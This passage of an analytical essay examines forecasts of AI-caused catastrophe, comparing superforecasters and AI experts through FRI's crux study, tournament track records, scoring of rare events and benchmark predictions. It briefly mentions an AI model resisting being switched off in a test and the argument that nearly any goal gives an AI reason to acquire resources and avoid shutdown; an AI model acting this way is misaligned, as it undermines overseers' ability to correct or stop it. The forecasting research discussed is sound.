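FRI combined the pair's two probabilities for the crux into one of about 22% and used it to calculate an expected gap of about 21.5 points, 1.2 points less than the current 22.7. FRI got the 1.2-point reduction by measuring disagreement on a logarithmic scale. A simple weighted average of the gaps in the table gives a reduction of about 1.0 point.

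Even this small reduction depends on combining the probabilities. With the concerned participant's own 31.5%, resolving the crux would leave the expected gap at 22.7 points, because her possible future estimates have to average out to her present one. The combined probability is lower than hers, so using it assumes that the sceptic is partly right about what evaluators will find.

The median sceptic was more open to persuasion than the one in this pair. The median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found the abilities, but he or she saw only a 1% chance that they would. The question can't resolve to "no" before the end of 2030. It resolves to "yes" only if evaluators find all three abilities, so a model resisting being switched off in a test wouldn't settle it on its own.

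Superforecasters as a group don't seem to have become much more worried since 2022. Their median estimate for AI catastrophe by 2100 was only slightly higher in LEAP's 2026 survey than in the XPT, although the two panels weren't the same people.

Several popular topics were poor cruxes. The median participant in each group wouldn't change their estimate if American economic growth averaged 4% a year until 2030, or if the US government required testing of AI systems before release. The groups did disagree about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. The concerned group put the chance at 43% and the sceptics at 2%. But participants were split on what such growth would mean. Ten thought it would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign that people could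 control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was on its way.

The most valuable crux for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates by 2030. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question wouldn't move at all. The sceptics' most valuable crux was whether the median XPT superforecaster would put AI extinction at 5% or more in 2030. FRI thinks this is most likely because people trust their peers to notice important new information, rather than because they want to conform. Either way, the 11 estimates in each group are not independent, so an analyst shouldn't put too much weight on their agreement.

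FRI concludes that each crux it tested would explain only about 5% to 10% of the disagreement. It didn't ask what participants would think if several surprising things happened together, though that might change their views much more.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would surpass people's cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. FRI also asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average wellbeing to below 4 on a scale of 10.

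| At least one of these outcomes | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group expected that if AI went badly wrong, it would do so this century, while the sceptics expected most of the danger later. The medians for the separate periods don't add up to the total because the middle forecaster can be a different person in each row.

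The sceptics thought very capable AI would take a long time to become more powerful than people. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". They expected some important tasks to keep needing people, as had happened with self-driving cars, and thought robots would lag well behind software. The median sceptic also saw a 20% chance, and the median concerned participant a 4% chance, that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, perhaps because of its cost or a collective decision.

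A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study objected that its focus on extinction was "confusing and possibly misleading", because extremely bad outcomes short of extinction might be about five times as likely. The results partly support this objection. At the end of the study, the concerned group's median for existential catastrophe was about 170 times the sceptics'. For AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. For the broader set of bad outcomes before 2100, the medians differed by less than a factor of five. The focus on existential catastrophe therefore makes the groups look further apart than they are on AI harm in general, but they still disagree greatly about mass death this century.

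The similar totals of 30% and 40% don't help an analyst much in deciding whom to trust, because they cover everything from misery to extinction, over a period for which nobody has a forecasting record. But they do show that people can give a low estimate for 2100 without believing AI is safe, and one sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### Different starting assumptions

FRI's last explanation is that the groups began from different assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so a forecast of rapid human extinction would need unusually strong evidence. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out as humans, a more intelligent species, spread across the continents.

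Each assumption amounts to a choice of base rate, and both have problems. Mammoths didn't design humans, test them or have any chance to switch them off, so their fate may be weak evidence about ours. The sceptics' assumption fits past technologies well, but none of those could outperform people at nearly all mental work, which the sceptics themselves expected AI to do by 2100. If AI does, past technologies become a less reliable guide.

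The groups also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Concerned participants gave weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, such as the argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Sceptics doubted that such reasoning was much use for forecasting and wanted evidence of AI systems behaving dangerously in practice. If the concerned group is right that developers may get few chances to correct a dangerous system, that evidence could arrive too late. But people who acted on every plausible chain of reasoning would prepare for many disasters that never happen.

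The same difference may affect how people expect society to respond. Optimists and pessimists in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 LEAP survey agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. People who think dangers usually develop slowly can more easily believe that early warnings will bring protective rules in time.

This explanation is the hardest of the four to test, because there is no set date by which events would show whether a general outlook is right. FRI noticed that the sceptics spent more time on each question and met more deadlines, and some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences, but neither difference shows who is right about AI. It would be more useful to know whether people who trust long theoretical arguments make better or worse forecasts, which FRI listed as a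 question for future research.

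## Does a good record on short questions carry over to catastrophe?

The superforecasters' record comes mostly from short-range questions about politics and economics. People who prefer the superforecasters' low estimates usually point to that record, since nobody chose AI experts or industry insiders for their accuracy.

### How the tournaments found superforecasters

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored a forecasting contest between five university teams. The questions ranged from oil prices to clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, and the team with the lowest average Brier score won. The Good Judgment Project, whose leaders included Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won every year. The project's thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts about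 more than 500 events, according to Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues' *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (2019).

At the end of each year, the project gave the most accurate 2% of its forecasters the title of superforecaster and put them in elite teams. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that in the second year the averaged forecasts of five such teams beat every rival research programme, as well as IARPA's targets for the fourth year.

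The project's best forecasts were 60% more accurate than the simple average of a control group who worked alone without training, and 40% more accurate than the other universities' forecasts. Those best forecasts came from a formula that gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the combined forecast towards 0 or 1, so the margins reflect more than the skill of superforecasters. Tetlock and colleagues credit the formula with a 35% improvement, and recruitment, training and teamwork with about 10% each. An analyst who asks only one superforecaster therefore gets only part of the advantage.

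Superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row across hundreds of questions, according to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*. Tetlock and colleagues write that they showed no regression to the mean, whereas their accuracy should have fallen back towards the average if they had merely been lucky. That may be true of the group, but some individuals slipped. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* found that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Among all forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65, where 0 would mean no linear relationship.

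Some of this persistence may come from the elite teams. After their first good year, superforecasters worked with other excellent forecasters, and the project's experiments showed that teamwork improves accuracy. Tetlock and colleagues wanted to test how superforecasters would have done without the title and how ordinary forecasters would have done with it.

Still, the evidence for a lasting skill is strong, though it took a lot of work to collect. Atanasov, Witkowski and Mellers (2024) point out that finding elite forecasters takes thousands of people answering hundreds of questions over several years, and that identifying them is less reliable in smaller studies.

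Forecasting skill may be less useful for distant events. The best forecasters were intelligent, open-minded and well informed about politics, but the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often they updated their forecasts. Participants had little chance to update their estimates for 2100 during the few months of the XPT. In their 2022 paper, Karger and colleagues expected the most useful people in tournaments on existential risk to be "short-range belief updaters" rather than "long-view visionaries".

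### Do superforecasters beat experts?

The idea that experts forecast badly comes in large part from Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, which tested about 29,000 predictions by 284 specialists. As Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) explain in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, the book showed that experts struggled to beat people from other fields and simple extrapolation from base rates, but not that their forecasts were worthless. Tetlock rejects the popular summary that they did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. The book also didn't test superforecasters, who hadn't been identified yet.

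In November 2013 the Washington Post's David Ignatius wrote that the best forecasters in the IARPA contest had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepted communications. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the research consultancy Arb examined this claim in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). The closest evidence they found was an unpublished study by IARPA's Seth Goldstein and colleagues. In that study, the Good Judgment Project was 34.7% more accurate over 139 questions than the intelligence agencies' internal prediction market, in which analysts bet on future events.

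But Goldstein's team compared the analysts with ordinary forecasters and superforecasters together, not with superforecasters alone. The project had also improved its forecasts with a weighting formula that the analysts' market didn't use. In IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), Leech and Yagudin write that a fair comparison leaves the project an advantage of about 10%, which isn't statistically significant. A simple average of the project's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts.

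Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' predictions, accepts much of this. Its executives Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler say they have no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. They also say that, the following year, a prediction market of superforecasters was about as accurate as the formula in Goldstein's study. This is some evidence for the superforecasters, but it is indirect and comes from an interested party.

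The analysts weren't necessarily experts on the questions, either. One commenter on Leech and Yagudin's review gave the hypothetical example of a specialist in Horn of Africa politics forecasting the price of the rouble.

Analysts' written reports are even harder to score, because they often express uncertainty in words. In one study, five other analysts read such reports and estimated the probabilities they implied, and the researchers concluded that the intelligence agencies' prediction market was more accurate than the reports. Mandel (2019) disputed this in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, noting that the readers' own accuracy correlated at 0.98 with the accuracy of the forecasts they extracted. The study may therefore have measured the readers' skill rather than the quality of the reports.

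A better comparison comes from 217 questions about infectious diseases. Experienced forecasters were 3% more accurate than the average expert, and experts who also had forecasting experience did best. These experts had volunteered to make forecasts, so they may have been better at it than most of their colleagues.

Leech and Yagudin conclude that top forecasters have a small advantage over experts in the fields that researchers have studied, such as politics. They think expertise might matter more in complex fields such as machine learning, though they have only 40% confidence in that.

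Even a small advantage can be a good reason to consult forecasters. IFP notes that anyone can check a forecaster's score, but outsiders find it hard to tell which experts are best. So a policymaker may have to choose between an excellent forecaster and an average expert. But a 3% or 10% advantage in accuracy on diseases or politics is no reason to think that AI experts have overestimated the chance of extinction eightfold.

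### Forecasts for decades ahead

Researchers can score only a few old long-range forecasts because, as Open Philanthropy observed, so many were imprecise. Tetlock had a small collection of precise ones. He asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 for the probability that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. Tetlock and colleagues chose these topics because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of predicting them.

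By 2022 all these forecasts had resolved. Specialists did better on nuclear weapons, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 for everyone else (lower is better). Three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, had declared themselves nuclear powers. Specialists had given them a 71% to 75% chance of doing so within 25 years, and the others 51% to 54%. On borders, specialists did no better than the rest, perhaps because the causes of border changes vary so much from case to case.

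The specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons also lasted. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), Tetlock and colleagues measured how well each group separated events that happened from events that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Between the 5-year and 25-year forecasts, the specialists' score fell from 0.98 to 0.97 and the others' from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

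So accuracy at long range doesn't always drop to chance. But only the specialists had an advantage, and the study included no superforecasters. The samples were also tiny, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that sceptics could attribute the results to easy questions in a calm period of history.

The 1997 group also forecast whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, a question closer to AI catastrophe. On average, specialists gave this an 11% chance and the others gave it 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, but the outcome was only about 1.09 times as likely on their forecast as on the others' (0.89 ÷ 0.82). Someone who first thought the two groups equally likely to be right should now put the specialists' chance at 52%.

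If someone had used a nuclear weapon in the first ten years, the specialists would have had the worse average Brier score, 0.85 against 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues warn that a surprise catastrophe will ruin the scores of top forecasters who were more dismissive of the risk than others. The specialists' record is also little help in judging forecasts of the more distant future, because the two groups gave almost the same chance of nuclear use within a century, 40% and 42%.

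### Telling 0.38% from 3%

Suppose one forecaster gives each of many independent events a 0.38% chance and another gives each a 3% chance. These were the superforecasters' and AI experts' medians in the XPT for extinction caused by AI by 2100. If an event doesn't happen, the first forecaster had given that outcome a 99.62% chance and the second 97%, so the result favours the first by 0.9962 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.027 to 1.

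With independent events, these ratios multiply. For the evidence to favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1, the number of non-events, n, has to satisfy

(0.9962 ÷ 0.97)ⁿ ≥ 20

n ≥ ln 20 ÷ ln(0.9962 ÷ 0.97) ≈ 112.4

so it takes 113 non-events in a row.

The first forecaster could easily fail this test even with a correct estimate. If the true chance is 0.38%, there is a 35% probability that at least one of the 113 events happens. A single event would favour the second forecaster by about 8 to 1, cutting the first one's lead from 20 to 1 down to about 2.5 to 1.

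The events also have to be independent. A hundred forecasts that different banks will survive the year don't count as a hundred tests, because one financial crisis could cause many of those banks to fail. The 113 questions would have to be about other rare events, so a forecaster who did well on them would still have to show that the same skill applies to AI.

Waiting a few years won't help much in judging which group is more accurate. The XPT medians for AI catastrophe by 2030 were 0.01% for superforecasters and 0.35% for AI experts. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, that will favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 1.003 to 1.

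If an event doesn't happen, the Brier scores of the forecasters who gave it 0.38% and 3% differ by only 0.0009. If an event happens, the scores of two people who gave it 70% and 73% differ by 0.017, about 19 times as much.

Brier scores help determine who becomes a superforecaster, but they can barely penalize large proportional errors on rare events. If an event's true probability is p, saying q instead adds (q − p)² to a forecaster's expected score, where lower is better. Saying 0.38% when the truth is 3% adds about 0.0007, while saying 55% when the truth is 50% adds 0.0025. A forecaster could therefore underestimate every rare disaster eightfold and still win a tournament by being slightly better than others on ordinary questions. The same applies to someone who overestimates rare disasters by that much, so superforecasters' scores are a poor guide to whether their estimates of such events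 are right, and aren't evidence that the estimates are too low.

Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for extreme risks, which penalises a forecaster by −ln of the probability they gave to what happened. If the rare event occurs, the forecaster who said 0.38% gets a penalty of 5.6, the one who said 3% gets 3.5, and anyone who said zero gets an infinite penalty. This gives forecasters a stronger reason to take small risks seriously, but it doesn't reduce the number of non-events needed to tell the 0.38% and 3% forecasters apart.

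Forecasts of human extinction can be scored only if extinction hasn't happened, so no scoring rule can penalize someone for underestimating the risk. Lower estimates will score better, and an estimate of zero will score best.

The tournament results also leave it unclear how well calibrated superforecasters are below 1%. When researchers rounded superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest 10%, their accuracy fell. Mellers and colleagues take this as a sign that superforecasters can reliably distinguish at least 12 levels of probability, but the result doesn't show that they can tell 0.38% from 3%. Tetlock's long-range study is even less help, because its participants could answer only in steps of 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero.

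Karger told the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris) that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". Before the XPT, he and colleagues had proposed simulated worlds in which forecasters could practise on probabilities below 1% and get feedback.

### Base rates and unprecedented events

Some habits that help forecasters win short tournaments might make them less accurate on questions about unprecedented events. The Good Judgment Project trained its forecasters to look at several groups of similar past events before considering the details of a case. On most political questions, this leads them to expect little change over the next few months, which is usually right. But the base rate of human extinction is either zero or depends on which analogy the forecaster picks. A base rate of zero doesn't rule out extinction, because every unprecedented event has a base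 rate of zero before it happens.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows how forecasters can go wrong by expecting little change. American intelligence was warning of a notable risk of an invasion from early December 2021, according to IFP, but users of the forecasting site Metaculus didn't put the probability above 50% until mid-February. On 18 February, days before the battle for Kyiv, they gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter the city. The forecasters in Tetlock's long-range study also underestimated how often borders would change over the first five years.

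These examples aren't conclusive. Metaculus is open to anyone, so its users aren't the same as superforecasters, and American intelligence agencies had secret information. Forecasters can also be quick to notice something new. One of the earliest warnings about COVID-19 came from an anonymous Metaculus user, when many public health experts were ignoring or playing down the risk.

The main reply to the argument is that most predicted upheavals don't happen. In 1963 John F. Kennedy projected 25 or more nuclear-armed states. Tetlock and colleagues counted nine in 2023. In the long-range study, when people who weren't specialists in nuclear weapons gave a country more than a 50% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power, they were wrong 45% of the time. Specialists were wrong 23% of the time. Someone who had discounted every dramatic prediction about nuclear weapons would have missed India,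 Pakistan and North Korea but avoided many more false alarms.

Kennedy's projection is an awkward example, though, because governments used sanctions and even military force to stop weapons programmes. A warning that persuades people to prevent a disaster looks like a false alarm afterwards. If warnings about AI work the same way, a low estimate could turn out to be right because people acted on a high one.

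The reply is a good argument against anyone who thinks AI extinction is likely, but it is much less useful for choosing between the medians in the XPT, because an expert who says 3% also thinks there is a 97% chance it won't happen. The experts would be right if one in 33 warnings of this kind came true, and the superforecasters would be right if one in 263 did. We would need a very long list of failed predictions to distinguish these rates, and people would first have to agree on which past warnings resemble the ones about AI.

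## Who has predicted AI progress better so far?

AI experts have forecast AI progress better than superforecasters, though both groups underestimated it. The best evidence comes from the XPT, because both groups answered its questions and 38 of those had resolved by mid-2025. Industry insiders have no comparable record, only scattered public predictions.

### The XPT's questions about AI

Four of the resolved questions were about how well AI would do on tests. MATH is a collection of problems from mathematics competitions, MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level, and QuALITY tests whether a model understands long passages of text. The fourth question asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did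 forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability that each group had put on the actual results:

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Each ratio shows how strongly that result favours the experts. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1. But better language models contributed to all four, so they are closer to one test than to four, and the combined ratio is probably far lower. Even 3 to 1 would be much stronger evidence than a catastrophe-free 2030 could provide.

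The experts did better, but still not well. They gave the Olympiad result less than a one-in-ten chance, and on average they gave the results that occurred a one-in-four chance.

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had already ranked the groups in the same order. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), he put Metaculus users and himself first on MATH and MMLU, then the XPT's AI experts, then its superforecasters, and finally forecasters he had hired through another platform, Hypermind. He was judging his own forecasts along with the others, and he had to use Metaculus's latest forecasts in place of the 2024 results, which weren't yet known. FRI later used the actual results and found the same order for the XPT groups. Steinhardt also ranked Metaculus's open crowd above both XPT groups, so an analyst who wants a forecast of AI progress has more than two groups to choose from.

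Steinhardt suggests that experts may have done better than superforecasters simply because they knew about Minerva, a model that raised the best score on MATH from 7% to 50% in July 2022. In the XPT's first stage, which ran at about that time, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the score would pass 55% by 2024. They raised their forecasts in the later stage, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's results as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

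Both groups also expected spending on AI training to grow slowly. Superforecasters forecast growth of 6.4% to 11% a year and experts 5.7% to 19.5%, according to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated 34% to 91%. The experts' median for current spending, $60 million, matched Epoch AI's estimate, while the superforecasters' was $35 million. So the experts knew more about the present but still missed most of the growth. (These "experts" included specialists in other risks, because few AI experts answered.)

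Progress also sped up after the tournament. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch AI's AI capabilities index grew about 90% faster from April 2024 than in the two years before. That may excuse some of the error on the Olympiad, but it is a weaker excuse for MATH and MMLU, where the best scores had already reached 69.6% and 86.4% by June 2023.

### Why the overall scores were level

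Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of XPT participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Most of the questions covered topics other than AI benchmarks, such as bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture, and many were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Nearly everyone scores well on such questions, so including them makes the groups look closer in accuracy than they were on AI.

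The experts also did worse on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had forecast 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

Experts on AI and on climate technology both expected faster change in their field than superforecasters did, though the two groups of experts were different people. The experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. The AI experts may therefore have done better partly because specialists tend to be optimistic about the pace of their own field, and AI happened to move fast. Two technologies are too few to distinguish such optimism from real insight.

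Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, making it slightly more accurate than the no-change formula but not more accurate than the trend formula. Participants clearly beat educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

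An analyst forecasting something slow-moving, such as the price of hydrogen, can therefore start with a trend line and may not need either group. A trend line doesn't help with forecasting extinction, because it gives zero for the same reason that the base rate does.

FRI then checked whether the more accurate participants had different views about long-term risk, and found correlations close to zero. Estimates from the most and least accurate quarters of participants did not differ consistently. This makes it hard to defend either a low or a high estimate by pointing to accuracy in the XPT. Accuracy may still matter, because 38 questions on such different subjects are only a rough measure of skill at forecasting AI.

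More XPT questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

### Newer forecasts

Forecasters were still underestimating AI in late 2025. In the LEAP survey of November and December that year, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

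The jump is smaller than it looks. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so only two of GPT-5.2's five were new. The score still came about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast. But the quarter of superforecasters with the highest forecasts had expected at least 60% by 2030.

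In 2025, 23% of LEAP's experts predicted that AI would saturate FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. The record on Tier 4, its hardest part, was then 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The technology site QbitAI reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of Tier 4, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

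A third forecast is about METR's time horizon, which Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced. It measures how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked what the horizon would be at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from a baseline of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

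Mythos therefore passed the public's forecast at once and nearly reached the other two. Ziegler and colleagues found that the horizon at a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the 80% horizon grows at that rate, it will reach about 6.7 hours by the end of December, nearly twice what experts and superforecasters expected. The official figure could be lower, because METR sometimes measures new models late or skips them, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

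This time, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did. They predicted that AI would manage eight-hour tasks at the 80% level by 2028, while experts predicted 2030.

According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the median superforecaster in LEAP expected AI to beat superforecasters by 2028 on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting ability. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* has since reported that several AI systems probably match superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the test compares today's AI with how superforecasters performed then. The objection is reasonable, although Good Judgment's business depends on superforecasters.

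Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. An analysis on Open Philanthropy's website, which pooled the questions from an earlier Metaculus tournament on AI, found no overall bias in either direction. A group that was very worried about AI also predicted most 2025 benchmark scores quite well. AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends, recruited its 421 members through X and a newsletter. Most were early in their careers, half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes like extinction. Epoch AI helped to analyse their forecasts for the end of 2025:

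| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
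| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Their forecasts of revenue and public concern were worse. They expected about half the revenue the companies reached, and more than three times as much public concern as there was. Respondents could also give a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue did.

AI Digest's survey had no comparison group of superforecasters, so these results don't show that worried people forecast AI better than superforecasters do. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly less accurately than those who expected such machines later, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

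Some of the outcomes also depend on companies' own reports. The FrontierMath score of about 25% at the start of the survey came from OpenAI's internal tests, while Epoch AI's best score for the same model was 18.7%. The final 40.7% came from Epoch AI's evaluation, so the true improvement was probably larger than the table shows.

### Insiders' predictions

Nobody has scored insiders the way the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) scores its panellists. Industry professionals in LEAP made much the same forecasts as the other experts, according to FRI's *Introducing LEAP* (2025). But the panel as a whole mostly expects far less progress than the leaders of AI companies do, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. An analyst can judge those leaders only by public statements that included a date and that somebody thought worth repeating. These tend to be bold, so they are a poor sample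 of what insiders believe.

In one of the best-known predictions, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and that it might be writing essentially all of it within a year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts Claude's share of the company's own merged code at more than 80% in May 2026. That figure is self-reported and comes from a company with unusually easy access to Claude. Even so, it is below 90% at least eight months after the deadline, so Amodei's prediction was wrong.

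Claude's share at Anthropic had been in the low single digits before February 2025. Amodei's forecast missed, but a forecast of 10% for the company by May 2026 would have missed by more.

In January 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the Millennium Prize Problems and might do so within a year or a year and a half. It turned out to be the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The year and a half ended in July 2026. In September, DeepMind's rival OpenAI claimed a Navier–Stokes result from an unreleased model, according to The Next Web.

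If mathematicians accept OpenAI's claim, Hassabis will have been nearly right about when AI could do this, but wrong about which company's AI would do it. Other predictions would look much worse. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problems, thought AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about them. LEAP's median expert gave AI a 20% chance of substantially helping to solve such a problem by 2030 (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

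*AI 2027*, a scenario whose lead author had left OpenAI the year before, overestimated AI progress in software. It implied a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by the end of August 2025. A comment on *tdko's shortform* (2025) put the actual figure at about 75%, and it was still 80.9% at the end of the year. Flaws in the benchmark account for some of the shortfall. OpenAI's audit in February 2026 found that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the full set of 500, so a model that hadn't seen the answers might not have scored much above 84%.

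The boldest economic predictions can't be scored yet. Some industry leaders, according to Wladawsky-Berger, expect overall unemployment of at least 10% to 20% by 2030, while LEAP's median expert expects white-collar employment to grow by 2%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the economist Tyler Cowen that two or three people with AI would be running billion-dollar companies within about two and a half years, and thought it could happen sooner. LEAP's median expert gave an even chance to a harder outcome, that three companies with at most five employees each would be valued at $10 billion or more each by the end of 2032.

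From these few cases, company leaders seem to predict advances too early and expert panels too late. This tentatively suggests treating a leader's date as the earliest plausible date rather than a best guess.

Insiders have a clear advantage on short-range questions because they can see results before the public does. A participant in both the XPT and the Hypermind contest wrote that he had left the MMLU question unanswered because he had known GPT-4's score for months before it was public. He could have made a nearly perfect forecast without any special judgement about AI. An insider's success at predicting the next model may therefore be weak evidence of how well they can predict AI's effects on the world in 2050.

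### Does underestimating progress mean underestimating danger?

Knowing which group best predicts AI progress is "a key input for weighting longer-horizon forecasts", according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field. A better record of predicting AI progress would be a strong argument for the experts' risk estimates if superforecasters gave low estimates mainly because they expected AI to remain weak.

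FRI's survey after the XPT makes it possible to check. It asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070, meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour entirely or that would transform the economy just as deeply. In a separate question, they assumed explosive growth instead, with world output in a single year more than 15% above its previous record. Hadshar reports these medians for human extinction:

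| Period and assumption | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2100, explosive growth by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2200, explosive growth by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

The first row differs from the XPT's main results because it includes only the 78 superforecasters and 21 AI experts who also answered the later survey.

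Assuming that AGI arrives by 2070 more than quadruples the superforecasters' estimate and triples the experts'. But even with that assumption, the superforecasters' median is only half of what the experts gave without it. Benchmark results could at most persuade superforecasters that AGI is coming soon, and by their own account that would raise their estimate to about 1%.

If both groups assume that AGI arrives by 2070, the ratio between their estimates falls from 8.9 to about 6. Different expectations about whether AGI will arrive by then therefore account for about 18% of the gap on a logarithmic scale, and the rest reflects disagreement about what happens once AGI exists. Assuming explosive growth instead closes about half the gap on the same scale, mostly because the experts gave a lower estimate in that case than they did for AGI. In percentage points, the gap widens under both assumptions.

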